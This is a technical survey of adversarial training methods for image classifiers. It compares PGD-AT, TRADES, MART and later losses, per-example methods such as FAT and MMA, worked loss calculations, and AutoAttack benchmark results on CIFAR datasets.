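# Improvements to Adversarial Training since PGD-AT and TRADES: Losses, Algorithms, Training Cost and Extra Data

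## What adversarial training does and the two standard recipes

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model robust by training it on inputs that an algorithm has altered to fool it, with new ones generated as the model changes. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of an image and return a probability for each possible class. An ordinary classifier can label almost every photograph in a test set correctly and still fail on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs deliberately changed, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the model gets them wrong.

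Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the fact that a network responds to small changes much as a weighted sum of its inputs would. If a sum over n inputs has weights of average size m, moving every input by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by ε × m × n. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes that supplies most of the numbers in this field, n is 32 × 32 pixels times three colours, or 3,072, so changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output.

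An attacker without limits could replace the image with a different one, so researchers fix a *perturbation budget*, ε, the largest change allowed. They usually measure it in the ℓ∞ norm, which caps the change to each pixel value separately. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 8 steps on a pixel's scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it is 4/255. Models are scored on clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images they classify correctly, and robust accuracy, the share they still classify correctly when an attack alters the images within the budget. A robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack, because even a model that isn't robust can score well against a weak one.

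### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights θ to make a loss L small on average over the training images x and their labels y. The usual loss is cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, kept all of this except the place where the loss is measured. They took it at the worst image within the budget:

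min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the image and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack that keeps the weights fixed and searches for the δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which keeps the attacked images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no allowed change could fool the model.

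Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice an attack approximates it. Goodfellow and colleagues had supplied the cheapest approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel value by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

This is the best possible attack if the loss is a straight slope across the whole allowed region. When the loss curves, a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes k shorter steps of size α, and recomputes the gradient before each one:

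xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

After each step, the projection Π moves any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps.

PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum, so that the model trains only against weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at many different points but reached very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. Training on FGSM examples did not give this protection, because at large perturbation budgets the networks overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, and PGD could still fool them.

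### One iteration of PGD-AT

The 2017 recipe, now known as PGD-AT, trains with cross-entropy on PGD examples and nothing else. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, all on the scale from 0 to 255. One iteration goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point inside its budget. A pixel value of 100 may start anywhere from 92 to 108.
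3. Run the network on the images and compute the cross-entropy against the true labels. Then propagate the gradient back to the pixels, leaving the weights alone.
4. Move every pixel value by 2 in the direction of its gradient's sign, and project. If the pixel above started at 107 and the sign is positive, it would reach 109, so projection puts it at 108.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken seven steps.
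6. Run the network on the finished images, compute the cross-entropy once more, and this time propagate the gradient to the weights and update them.

The clean images never enter the loss. The justification for step 6 is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case δ also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold, since common network components are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on observing that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

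They also found that network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The model has to keep a whole box around each image on the right side of its decision boundary (the surface where its answer switches between classes). This takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points. Small networks trained with PGD sometimes learned nothing and assigned every image to the same class.

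### TRADES: splitting the robust error

PGD-AT offers no control over how much clean accuracy the model gives up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a loss that does, and called the method TRADES. It starts from a piece of bookkeeping. An image counts towards the robust error if some allowed change makes the model wrong. There are only two ways for that to happen. Either the model is wrong about the clean image already, or it is right about the clean image but the decision boundary runs so close that an allowed change crosses it. So

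robust error = clean error + boundary error

with nothing left over. To train on this sum one needs smooth stand-ins for both terms, because a count of errors has no useful gradient.

Zhang and colleagues derived the stand-ins for the two-class case, with labels y of −1 and +1 and a score f(x) whose sign is the model's answer. The model is wrong when f(x)·y is zero or negative. If a smooth loss φ is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative, the average of φ(f(x)·y) is never below the clean error. A boundary error requires f(x) and f(x′) to differ in sign for some allowed x′. Their product is then zero or negative, so the maximum of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) over the allowed x′ is at least 1 for any positive constant λ. This second term measures whether the model's answer on the attacked image matches its answer on the clean one, without using the label.

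With more than two classes, the clean term becomes cross-entropy, and the disagreement term becomes, as *THAT* (2021) describes it, the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The TRADES loss for one image is therefore

cross-entropy(clean prediction, y) + β · max over x′ of KL(clean prediction ‖ attacked prediction)

where β is 1/λ in the original notation. The proofs cover the two-class case. Zhang and colleagues call the step to many classes a heuristic, so the evidence for the loss that people actually use is experimental.

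PGD-AT and TRADES also use different attacks. PGD-AT perturbs the image to increase the loss on the true label, whereas TRADES perturbs it to make the prediction differ from the prediction on the clean image. This difference and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so an attack that started there would never move. TRADES therefore adds a tiny amount of random noise first and takes its steps from that point (ten on CIFAR-10).

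The weight β sets the exchange rate between the two errors. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and measured robust accuracy under PGD-20:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The returns from raising β shrink quickly. Going from β = 3 to β = 5 lowered clean accuracy by two points and raised robust accuracy by one point.

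Zhang and colleagues proved that clean accuracy and robustness can conflict, using an example in which inputs lie on a line and the true label flips every ε. The classifier with no clean error has 100% robust error, while one that always gives the same answer has 50% of each. But the true label in this example changes within the perturbation budget, and researchers choose the budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet so that it should not. The example therefore doesn't show how much of the clean accuracy lost on real images is due to the task and how much to the training method.

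### Both losses on one image

Suppose a model classifies an image into one of three classes, and class 1 is correct. The model assigns the classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the clean image and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for the attacked image, so the attack has succeeded. The two recipes would generate somewhat different attacked images, but this example uses the same one for both to keep the calculations comparable.

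PGD-AT looks only at the attacked probability of the true class. Its loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92.

The clean term of the TRADES loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.357. The KL divergence between the clean and adversarial predictions is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.2085. With β = 6, the total loss is 0.357 + 6 · 0.2085 = 1.61.

The two totals are on different scales, so they don't show that TRADES penalises this image more. Changing the predictions and comparing how each loss responds is more informative. Suppose the model became less sure of the clean image and gave it the same probabilities as the attacked one, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. It would now misclassify both. The PGD-AT loss would stay at 0.92, while the TRADES loss would fall from 1.61 to 0.92 because the penalty for disagreement vanishes. At β = 1, the same change would raise the TRADES loss from 0.57 to 0.92. The change lowers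 the loss only when β is above about 2.7. A large β can therefore reward a model for consistent mistakes, which helps explain why clean accuracy falls as β grows.

### The original results

On CIFAR-10 in 2017, the PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, so a stronger attack took ten points off the score of an unchanged model. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues reported 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under PGD-20 for TRADES with β = 6. In their own test of PGD-AT, under the same attack, it kept 47.04%. With β = 1, TRADES had 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, slightly ahead of PGD-AT on both counts. (Their budget was 0.031, a hair under 8/255.)

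These figures are history now, but later papers still measure themselves against the two recipes. Reading those comparisons takes three more ideas.

Gradient masking makes a model appear more robust than it is. FGSM and PGD both follow the model's gradient, so they fail when it is zero, random or wrong, even though another method could still find adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from a single leading conference depended on this effect. They broke six completely and one partially, and judged PGD-AT to be free of gradient masking. Warning signs include a one-step attack beating a multi-step one and a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the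 absence of such signs does not prove robustness.

AutoAttack is the standard remedy for weak or badly tuned attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The variety matters, since accuracy on one CIFAR-10 defence was 89.48% under the PGD version with cross-entropy and 0% under the other PGD version. Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, by more than ten points in 13 cases. PGD-AT scored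 44.04% and TRADES 53.08%. Both were about three points below their original results, and the gap between them remained, which reflects well on the original evaluations and lends some support to the conjecture about PGD. An AutoAttack score is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack outside the set may succeed where these four fail.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that ranks robust image classifiers, mainly by their AutoAttack score. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, fixed the budgets (8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, in the ℓ∞ norm) and ran the evaluations themselves. They excluded models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop for each input, because such models tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust. Each entry lists the architecture, marks the use of extra training data, and is flagged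 if the AutoAttack result looks unreliable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024. Their average AutoAttack accuracy was 53.44%, about the level of the original TRADES model, and the best reached 75.28% with 93.6% clean accuracy.

### What the recipes left to fix

The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk since 2017 but remains. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found an average gap of 7.59 points. For more than half of the models, the baseline came from a related architecture, but the average gap was similar, 7.92 points, for the 41 with an exact match. The most robust model was 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier of any kind.

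Under both recipes, robust accuracy on test images can fall late in training while the training loss keeps improving, a problem known as robust overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues already guarded against this in 2014 by using the error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training, since the error on clean ones had levelled off.

The attack also makes training slower. With seven PGD steps, each weight update takes eight forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Attacking with a single step reduces the computation but can cause catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list catastrophic overfitting among four main open challenges in their survey, *Adversarial Training*.

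Finally, robust models benefit from more data than the standard training sets contain. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests came from Carmon and colleagues, who added unlabelled images to the training set. Its accuracy was 59.53% under AutoAttack, more than six points above TRADES, and 89.69% on clean images, nearly five points above. This comparison is rough because the two models differ in more than their training data. TRADES is well suited to unlabelled images because the disagreement term in its loss doesn't use labels.

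## Choosing the loss function

The disagreement term in TRADES ignores the label, so a model can lower its loss by making the same wrong prediction on the clean and attacked images. Many later losses try to fix this fault or a related one. To compare them, let p be the model's probabilities for the clean image and q its probabilities for the attacked image, with p_y and q_y for the true class y. PGD-AT minimises −ln q_y, and TRADES minimises −ln p_y + β · KL(p ‖ q).

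### MART: images the model already gets wrong

Making a network's prediction on an attacked image match its prediction on the clean image achieves little if the clean prediction is wrong. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested how much misclassified images matter. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT until it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They then selected the 13% it got wrong and an equal number it got right, and retrained the network several times, treating one of the two groups differently each time.

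Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during training drastically reduced robustness to PGD-20, while leaving the correctly classified group unattacked barely reduced it. For the misclassified images, the choice of loss mattered more than the strength of the attack. Attacking them with FGSM instead of PGD-10 made almost no difference, but adding a KL penalty improved robustness, and it helped more on these images than on the correctly classified ones.

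The loss they built from this, MART (misclassification aware adversarial training), is

−ln q_y − ln(1 − max over k ≠ y of q_k) + λ · KL(p ‖ q) · (1 − p_y)

The first two terms form a "boosted" cross-entropy. The second penalises the probability of the strongest wrong class, so the model has to favour the correct class by a margin. The factor 1 − p_y gives the KL penalty more weight on images the model misclassifies and less on images it already handles well. Wang and colleagues use a smooth factor because a hard yes-or-no test for misclassification has no useful gradient.

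In the three-class example from the previous section, p is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The boosted cross-entropy is −ln 0.4 − ln 0.5 = 1.61, which happens to equal the TRADES total at β = 6. With λ = 5, the full MART loss is 1.61 + 5 × 0.21 × 0.3 = 1.92.

The gradients of the two losses are more informative than their total values. A network produces raw class scores, called logits, which softmax converts into probabilities, and training raises or lowers these logits. On the attacked image, the gradient with respect to the logits is q − y for PGD-AT and β · (q − p) for TRADES, where q and p are the predicted probabilities on the attacked and clean images, and y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. PGD-AT therefore pulls the attacked prediction towards the label, while TRADES pulls it towards the clean prediction, even if that prediction is wrong.

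Take a second image that the model misclassifies even when clean, with p = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and q = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The upward push on the true class's logit for the attacked image is as follows:

| Clean prediction | PGD-AT | TRADES (β = 6) | MART (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (0.7 for the true class) | 0.60 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Wrong (0.3 for the true class) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.62 |

The columns have different scales, so values can only be compared within a column. When the clean prediction changes from right to wrong, the push from TRADES drops to a third of its earlier size, while the other two grow.

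TRADES also has a cross-entropy term on the clean image, but for the misclassified image the KL penalty almost cancels that term's correction. The penalty acts on the clean logits too, moving them towards the prediction on the attacked image. The cross-entropy pushes the true class's clean logit up by 0.70, and the penalty pushes it down by 0.68.

A drawback of MART is that it drops the clean cross-entropy entirely. On the clean image, the label affects the loss only through the factor 1 − p_y, so raising p_y lowers the loss only to the extent that the clean and attacked predictions disagree.

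In the original CIFAR-10 tests, MART kept 55.57% robust accuracy under PGD-20, against 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for PGD-AT, with clean accuracy similar to that of TRADES. On the larger WRN-34-10 (a WideResNet with depth 34 and width 10, the usual convolutional network in this field), MART led TRADES by 2.2 points at each method's best checkpoint. Wang and colleagues also tested changes to the loss separately on ResNet-18, and robustness fell when they dropped the KL term, dropped the factor 1 − p_y, or replaced the boosted cross-entropy with the ordinary one. They checked for gradient masking with a gradient-free attack, which did no better than PGD. They did not report AutoAttack, and later AutoAttack results are less favorable to MART.

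### IKL and SCORE: how to measure disagreement

MART keeps the KL divergence and changes its weight. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, looked inside the divergence itself. They proved that, as far as gradients are concerned, KL(p ‖ q) is the same as the sum of two simpler losses. With o for the clean logits and o′ for the attacked ones, the sum is

¼ · Σ over j, k of p_j p_k · [(o_j − o_k) − (o′_j − o′_k)]² − Σ over j of p_j ln q_j

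The first part is a weighted squared error over every pair of classes. The error is the change in the gap between their logits from before the attack to after it, and the weight is the product of their clean probabilities. In the running example, the gap between classes 1 and 2 falls from 1.25 to −0.22, and its weight is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The second part is a cross-entropy that uses the clean prediction as a soft label.

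The equivalence holds only if the squared error changes the clean logits while holding the attacked ones fixed, and the cross-entropy does the reverse. So the squared error is the part of TRADES that lowered the clean prediction in the example above.

Their improved version, IKL, makes two changes. It lets the squared error move the attacked logits as well, so training brings the two predictions toward each other. It also replaces the weights p_j p_k, which depend on a single prediction, with weights based on information about the whole class. The old weights nearly remove the squared error when the model makes a confident mistake, which is when it badly needs correcting. If p is (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and class 2 is wrong, the weight between the true class and class 2 is below 0.01, and the weight between classes 1 and 3 is 0.0001.

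The case for the first change is stronger outside adversarial training. In knowledge distillation, where a small network learns to copy a fixed teacher, the squared error moves only the teacher's logits, so it has no effect without the change. In TRADES, both parts already affect training, so the change only adjusts the balance between them. IKL adds a second weight to tune, since the two parts now have separate coefficients, and requires keeping track of the class-level weights. The extra computation should be negligible compared with a ten-step attack.

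*RegMix* (2025) also counters one-sidedness by adding a pair of symmetric KL terms between the predictions for an attacked image and for a second version of that image whose attack starts from a prior perturbation.

SCORE (self-consistent robust error), which Pang and colleagues proposed in 2022, changes the target as well as the measure. The usual robust error compares the model's prediction at the attacked image x′ with the correct answer at the clean image x. If the true class probabilities vary a little between x and x′, even a model that reproduces them perfectly has some robust error, and training pushes its predictions to vary less than the true probabilities do. SCORE compares the prediction at x′ with the correct answer at x′, so a perfect model has zero error. Under this definition, accuracy and robustness no longer conflict in the earlier example of labels that flip along a line.

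The definition is not directly usable because the correct probabilities at x′ are unknown. A true distance obeys the triangle inequality, which KL does not, so using one makes it possible to bound the new error from the known label at x. In practice, one replaces the KL term with a squared distance between the probability vectors. For the running example, it is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, close to the KL value of 0.21. The two differ more in extreme cases, because the squared distance cannot exceed 2, while KL grows without limit as the attack drives a class's probability to zero. This limit stops a few very hard images from dominating a batch. It also weakens the gradient on confident mistakes, because a saturated softmax barely responds to changes in the logits.

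### LBGAT and HAT: help from an ordinary model

A network with ordinary training has much better clean accuracy than a robust one, and two methods use such a network as a guide. The first, LBGAT (learnable boundary guided adversarial training), dates from 2021. Cui and colleagues describe it as using naturally trained models to regularise the decision boundary. It trains an ordinary network and a robust network side by side with the loss

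cross-entropy(ordinary model on x, y) + ‖ robust logits at x′ − ordinary logits at x ‖²

and can add the TRADES penalty on top. The robust network learns to give an attacked image the logits that the ordinary network gives the clean one. These carry more information than a bare label, for instance that a particular cat looks slightly like a dog. Training needs memory for a second network, but the attack runs only on the robust one and the guide is no longer needed after training.

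*D2R* (2025) keeps the guide but argues that squared error alone is too imprecise, so it adds a KL term, which is highly sensitive to small changes in probability. SCORE had dropped KL, so the field has not settled on how to measure disagreement.

HAT (helper-based adversarial training), from Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli in 2022, targets a different source of lost clean accuracy. Adversarial training can push the decision boundary further from an image than the budget requires, and the excess margin takes territory from neighbouring classes. HAT therefore adds a helper example beyond the attacked image, at x + 2δ, and labels it with the class that an ordinary network gives to x + δ. The loss is

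cross-entropy(p, y) + β · KL(p ‖ q) + γ · cross-entropy(prediction at x + 2δ, helper label)

The attacked image at distance δ should keep its class, while the helper example at twice that distance is allowed to have a different one, which keeps the decision boundary between them. The method requires an ordinary model trained beforehand, an extra pass for each helper example, and a value for γ. It also relies on the ordinary model's mistakes to identify which class lies in a given direction.

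### A quadratic upper bound on the attacked loss

The attack used in training may also be too weak, above all when it takes only one step. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and minimise an upper bound on the attacked loss. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its curvature never exceeds ½. If d is the change that the attack causes in the logits, it follows that

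attacked loss ≤ clean loss + d · (p − y) + ¼ · ‖d‖²

The middle term is the slope of the clean loss along the direction in which the attack moved the logits, and the last term limits how far the logits move. In the running example, with log-probabilities as logits, the three terms are 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29. They add up to 1.00, slightly above the true attacked loss of 0.92.

The result looks much like TRADES, since it combines a clean loss with a penalty for changing the prediction. But the penalty also depends on the label, through p − y, and there is no β to choose. The upward push on the attacked image's true class is 0.90 for the misclassified image above and 0.58 for the correctly classified one, so this loss also pushes harder when the clean prediction is wrong.

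You and Lee expect the bound to overcorrect late in training, when a fairly robust model no longer needs such pessimism. They therefore tested a static version, which uses the bound throughout, and a decreasing version, which shifts linearly from the bound to the ordinary attacked loss. All runs below used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 100 epochs, a ten-step attack and a single consumer graphics card:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Hours |
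|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 81.53% | 48.33% | 2.34 |
| PGD-AT with static bound | 80.24% | 49.91% | 2.64 |
| PGD-AT with decreasing bound | 82.78% | 49.02% | 2.64 |
| TRADES | 82.11% | 50.16% | 3.50 |

The static bound gained 1.6 points over PGD-AT and took 13% longer. TRADES was still better on both accuracies, so the bound's advantage here is speed. It is unclear how much of that advantage would remain if the code were rewritten. Both TRADES and the bound add a clean image to each update. This adds 0.3 hours for the bound, while TRADES took 1.2 hours longer than PGD-AT.

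The bound is meant to help most with single-step attacks, but its results there vary. It raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM, a one-step method with stronger initial noise. For FGSM-RS, which takes one step from a random start, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48% and clean accuracy by 13 points. You and Lee attribute the drop to badly chosen attack points, which cause the bound to smooth the loss in the wrong places.

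### Losses compared under equal conditions

Papers that propose a loss often change the network, the schedule or the data as well, so their headline numbers don't isolate the effect of the loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with all three older losses on the same schedule, as baselines for a new network module. Each model was trained for 100 epochs against a ten-step attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200.

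| Dataset and network | PGD-AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.28% | 46.98% | 45.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 48.18% | 49.33% | 48.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 21.26% | 23.05% | 22.19% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 23.70% | 25.51% | 23.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 16.42% | 14.80% | 16.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-34-10 | 18.79% | 18.20% | 19.31% |

TRADES leads on both CIFAR datasets, and MART comes second. Under PGD-20, however, MART leads among the same models on CIFAR-10, with 52.12% on ResNet-18 against 51.59% for TRADES. TRADES is ahead again, with 48.93% against 48.25%, when the attack maximises the gap between the strongest wrong class and the true class (the Carlini–Wagner loss) instead of the cross-entropy. So on these models, PGD-20 overestimates the robustness of MART more than that of TRADES.

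That does not fully explain the original MART results, because Wang and colleagues also found a lead of more than six points under the Carlini–Wagner loss. They trained with a lower learning rate and a much stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which may account for part of the difference. MART's five-point advantage is still a weak reason to prefer its loss, since it shrinks to half a point under the same attack on another schedule.

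The order reverses on Tiny ImageNet, with MART first and TRADES last on both networks. This may be because TRADES is weak on images that the model misclassifies before any attack, which are common on Tiny ImageNet, where clean test accuracy is only about 50%. CIFAR-100 is evidence against this being the full explanation, because TRADES still ranks first there even though the ResNet-18 models misclassify about 40% of clean test images.

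The ranking also depends on the network architecture. Gonçalves and colleagues propose a module that rescales activations to dampen the effect of an attack. With it, the WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 reached 51.62% with PGD-AT, 51.41% with TRADES and 50.59% with MART. The module added 3.4 points to PGD-AT and 2.1 to TRADES, so TRADES lost the lead it had without the module.

### Why the strongest recipes still use TRADES

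*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that the leading recipe based on generated images and several of its successors up to 2025 use the TRADES loss. The paper also uses TRADES in its own CIFAR-10 experiments, with 1, 20 and 50 million generated images.

A matched comparison of TRADES and IKL suggests why there has been little pressure to switch losses. On a WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images, TRADES reaches 67.31% under AutoAttack with 92.44% clean accuracy, and IKL reaches 67.75% with 92.16%. IKL's gain of 0.44 points is 44 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, and it loses 28 clean ones. Sampling error on a single score is about 0.47 points. The comparison is more precise than that figure implies because both models face the same test images, but it would still take several training runs to show that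 the difference is real. The TRADES score with generated images is 18 points above the WRN-34-10 result in the table above. Those two runs also differ in schedule and architecture, so the 18 points are only a rough guide to the effect of data, but they are far more than any new loss has gained.

Convenience probably matters too. The TRADES penalty doesn't use labels, so an incorrect label on a generated image affects only the clean term. In PGD-AT and in MART's boosted cross-entropy, the incorrect label would be the target for the attacked image. Researchers measuring the effect of a better image generator or a larger network also have good reason to keep the loss fixed. IKL differs from TRADES only in how it treats the KL term, so adopting it would refine the same method.

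The evidence that the choice of loss matters less as data grows is weak. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, TRADES beat PGD-AT by 1.2 to 2.7 points in the matched AutoAttack comparisons above, and with 20 million images IKL beat TRADES by 0.4 points. But these are different pairs of losses, and IKL may be a smaller improvement on TRADES than TRADES was on PGD-AT.

The original MART experiments compare MART with the TRADES loss at several amounts of extra data. Under a 20-step attack, MART's robust accuracy was 2.2 points higher with no extra images, 2.3 points higher with 100,000 unlabelled images and 1.9 points higher with 500,000. The lead barely shrank, but the network changed each time and the attack favours MART. MART also traded clean accuracy for part of its lead. With 500,000 extra images, its clean accuracy was 86.30%, compared with 89.70% for the TRADES loss. A proper test would train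 the same network with each loss on zero, one million and 20 million generated images, and evaluate every model with AutoAttack.

### Choosing β

TRADES is the sensible default for most people training a robust classifier, which leaves the choice of β. In the ResNet-18 sweep by Zhang and colleagues, raising β from 1 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by about 0.6 points for each point of robust accuracy gained. From 3 to 5, the drop per point gained was more than three times as large. The usual values of 5 or 6 therefore make sense if robust accuracy is the only target, but 3 or below may well be better for an application that mostly handles unaltered images.

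A lower β may also help on hard datasets. On the misclassified image in the example above, β = 6 cancelled nearly all of the push to correct the clean prediction, while β = 3 would leave about half of it. If the model still misclassifies many clean training images late in training, a smaller β is worth trying. TRADES's poor results on Tiny ImageNet are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

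A weight tuned for one loss is a poor guide to choosing the weight for another. MART uses λ = 5 and TRADES uses 6, but MART also multiplies λ by 1 − p_y, which reduces it to 1.5 on an image where the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.7. When Wang and colleagues varied the weight from 0.5 to 50 for both losses on ResNet-18, robustness under PGD-20 changed less for MART than for TRADES.

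A practical procedure is to set the lowest acceptable clean accuracy, train with β at 1, 3 and 6, and keep the most robust model that meets that accuracy. The comparison should use held-out validation images, so that the test set is used only for the final score, and should be repeated after a large change in network or data. Robustness should be measured with AutoAttack, or at least with an attack that includes a margin loss such as Carlini–Wagner, since PGD-20 alone ranked MART and TRADES in the wrong order on CIFAR-10.

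## Treating training examples differently

β applies the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy to every image. But some images lie so close to the decision boundary that one small attack step changes the model's prediction, while others are still classified correctly after the full attack. Several methods therefore vary either the strength of the attack on each image or the image's weight in the loss. MART varies the weight of its KL penalty from image to image, but its cross-entropy terms weight all images equally.

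### Friendly adversarial training: stopping once the label flips

PGD-AT takes a fixed number of attack steps, so it keeps perturbing an image after the model has misclassified it. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) argues that this can move the image far into another class's region, where its label is very hard to fit. In the seventh layer of an eight-layer network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, clean images of the two classes formed separate groups. PGD-20 mixed the groups badly, but stopping each attack as soon as the model misclassified the image kept them mostly apart.

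Friendly adversarial training (FAT) checks the model's prediction before each attack step and stops the attack τ steps after the first mistake. With τ = 0 the attack stops immediately, and with τ equal to the full number of steps FAT becomes PGD-AT. If the model never makes a mistake, the attack runs to the end. The justification is that a misclassified image adds one mistake to the robust error however far the attack pushes it past the boundary, so a point just past the boundary is enough to train on.

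Every skipped step saves a backward pass. The model becomes harder to fool during training, so fewer steps are skipped and the attacks grow stronger without a schedule. Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ rose, while robust accuracy levelled off at a τ of about 2, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend choosing τ from 0 to 3.

With TRADES at β = 6 on a WRN-34-10, early stopping raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points to 86.60%. Robust accuracy fell by only 0.6 points under PGD-20 and 0.2 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is a good trade-off. FAT also works with larger training budgets. PGD-AT on ResNet-18 failed when the budget rose above about 15/255. A WRN-32-10 trained with FAT at 16/255 reached 87.00% clean accuracy and 49.86% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at the usual 8/255.

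FAT compares less favourably with PGD-AT than it did in the original tests, which used the final checkpoint, by which time PGD-AT had lost robustness to overfitting. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compared the best checkpoints under PGD+, which restarts a 40-step attack five times. FAT's clean accuracy was 2.2 points higher than PGD-AT's, but its robust accuracy was about five points lower (46.14% against 51.28%).

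### MMA: a separate budget for each image

FAT still caps every attack at the same ε. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, replace this shared budget with each image's own margin, the size of the smallest change that makes the model wrong. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training minimises

sum over correctly classified images of max(0, d_max − margin) + β · sum over misclassified images of the clean loss

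An image stops contributing once its margin reaches d_max, so training concentrates on images whose margins are still small.

The margin is difficult to increase directly because it has no simple formula and changes whenever the weights change. Ding and colleagues proved that one can increase it by lowering the loss at the nearest point on the decision boundary. The true class and another class have equal scores at that point, so raising the true class's score there moves the boundary further from the image.

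To find the point approximately, MMA first runs PGD with a starting budget. If the predicted label changes, MMA searches back along the same direction for the place where it changed. Otherwise it searches further out. It then trains with cross-entropy at the resulting point. An image whose predicted label changes at 3/255 therefore gets an attack of size 3/255, and a larger one later if its margin grows.

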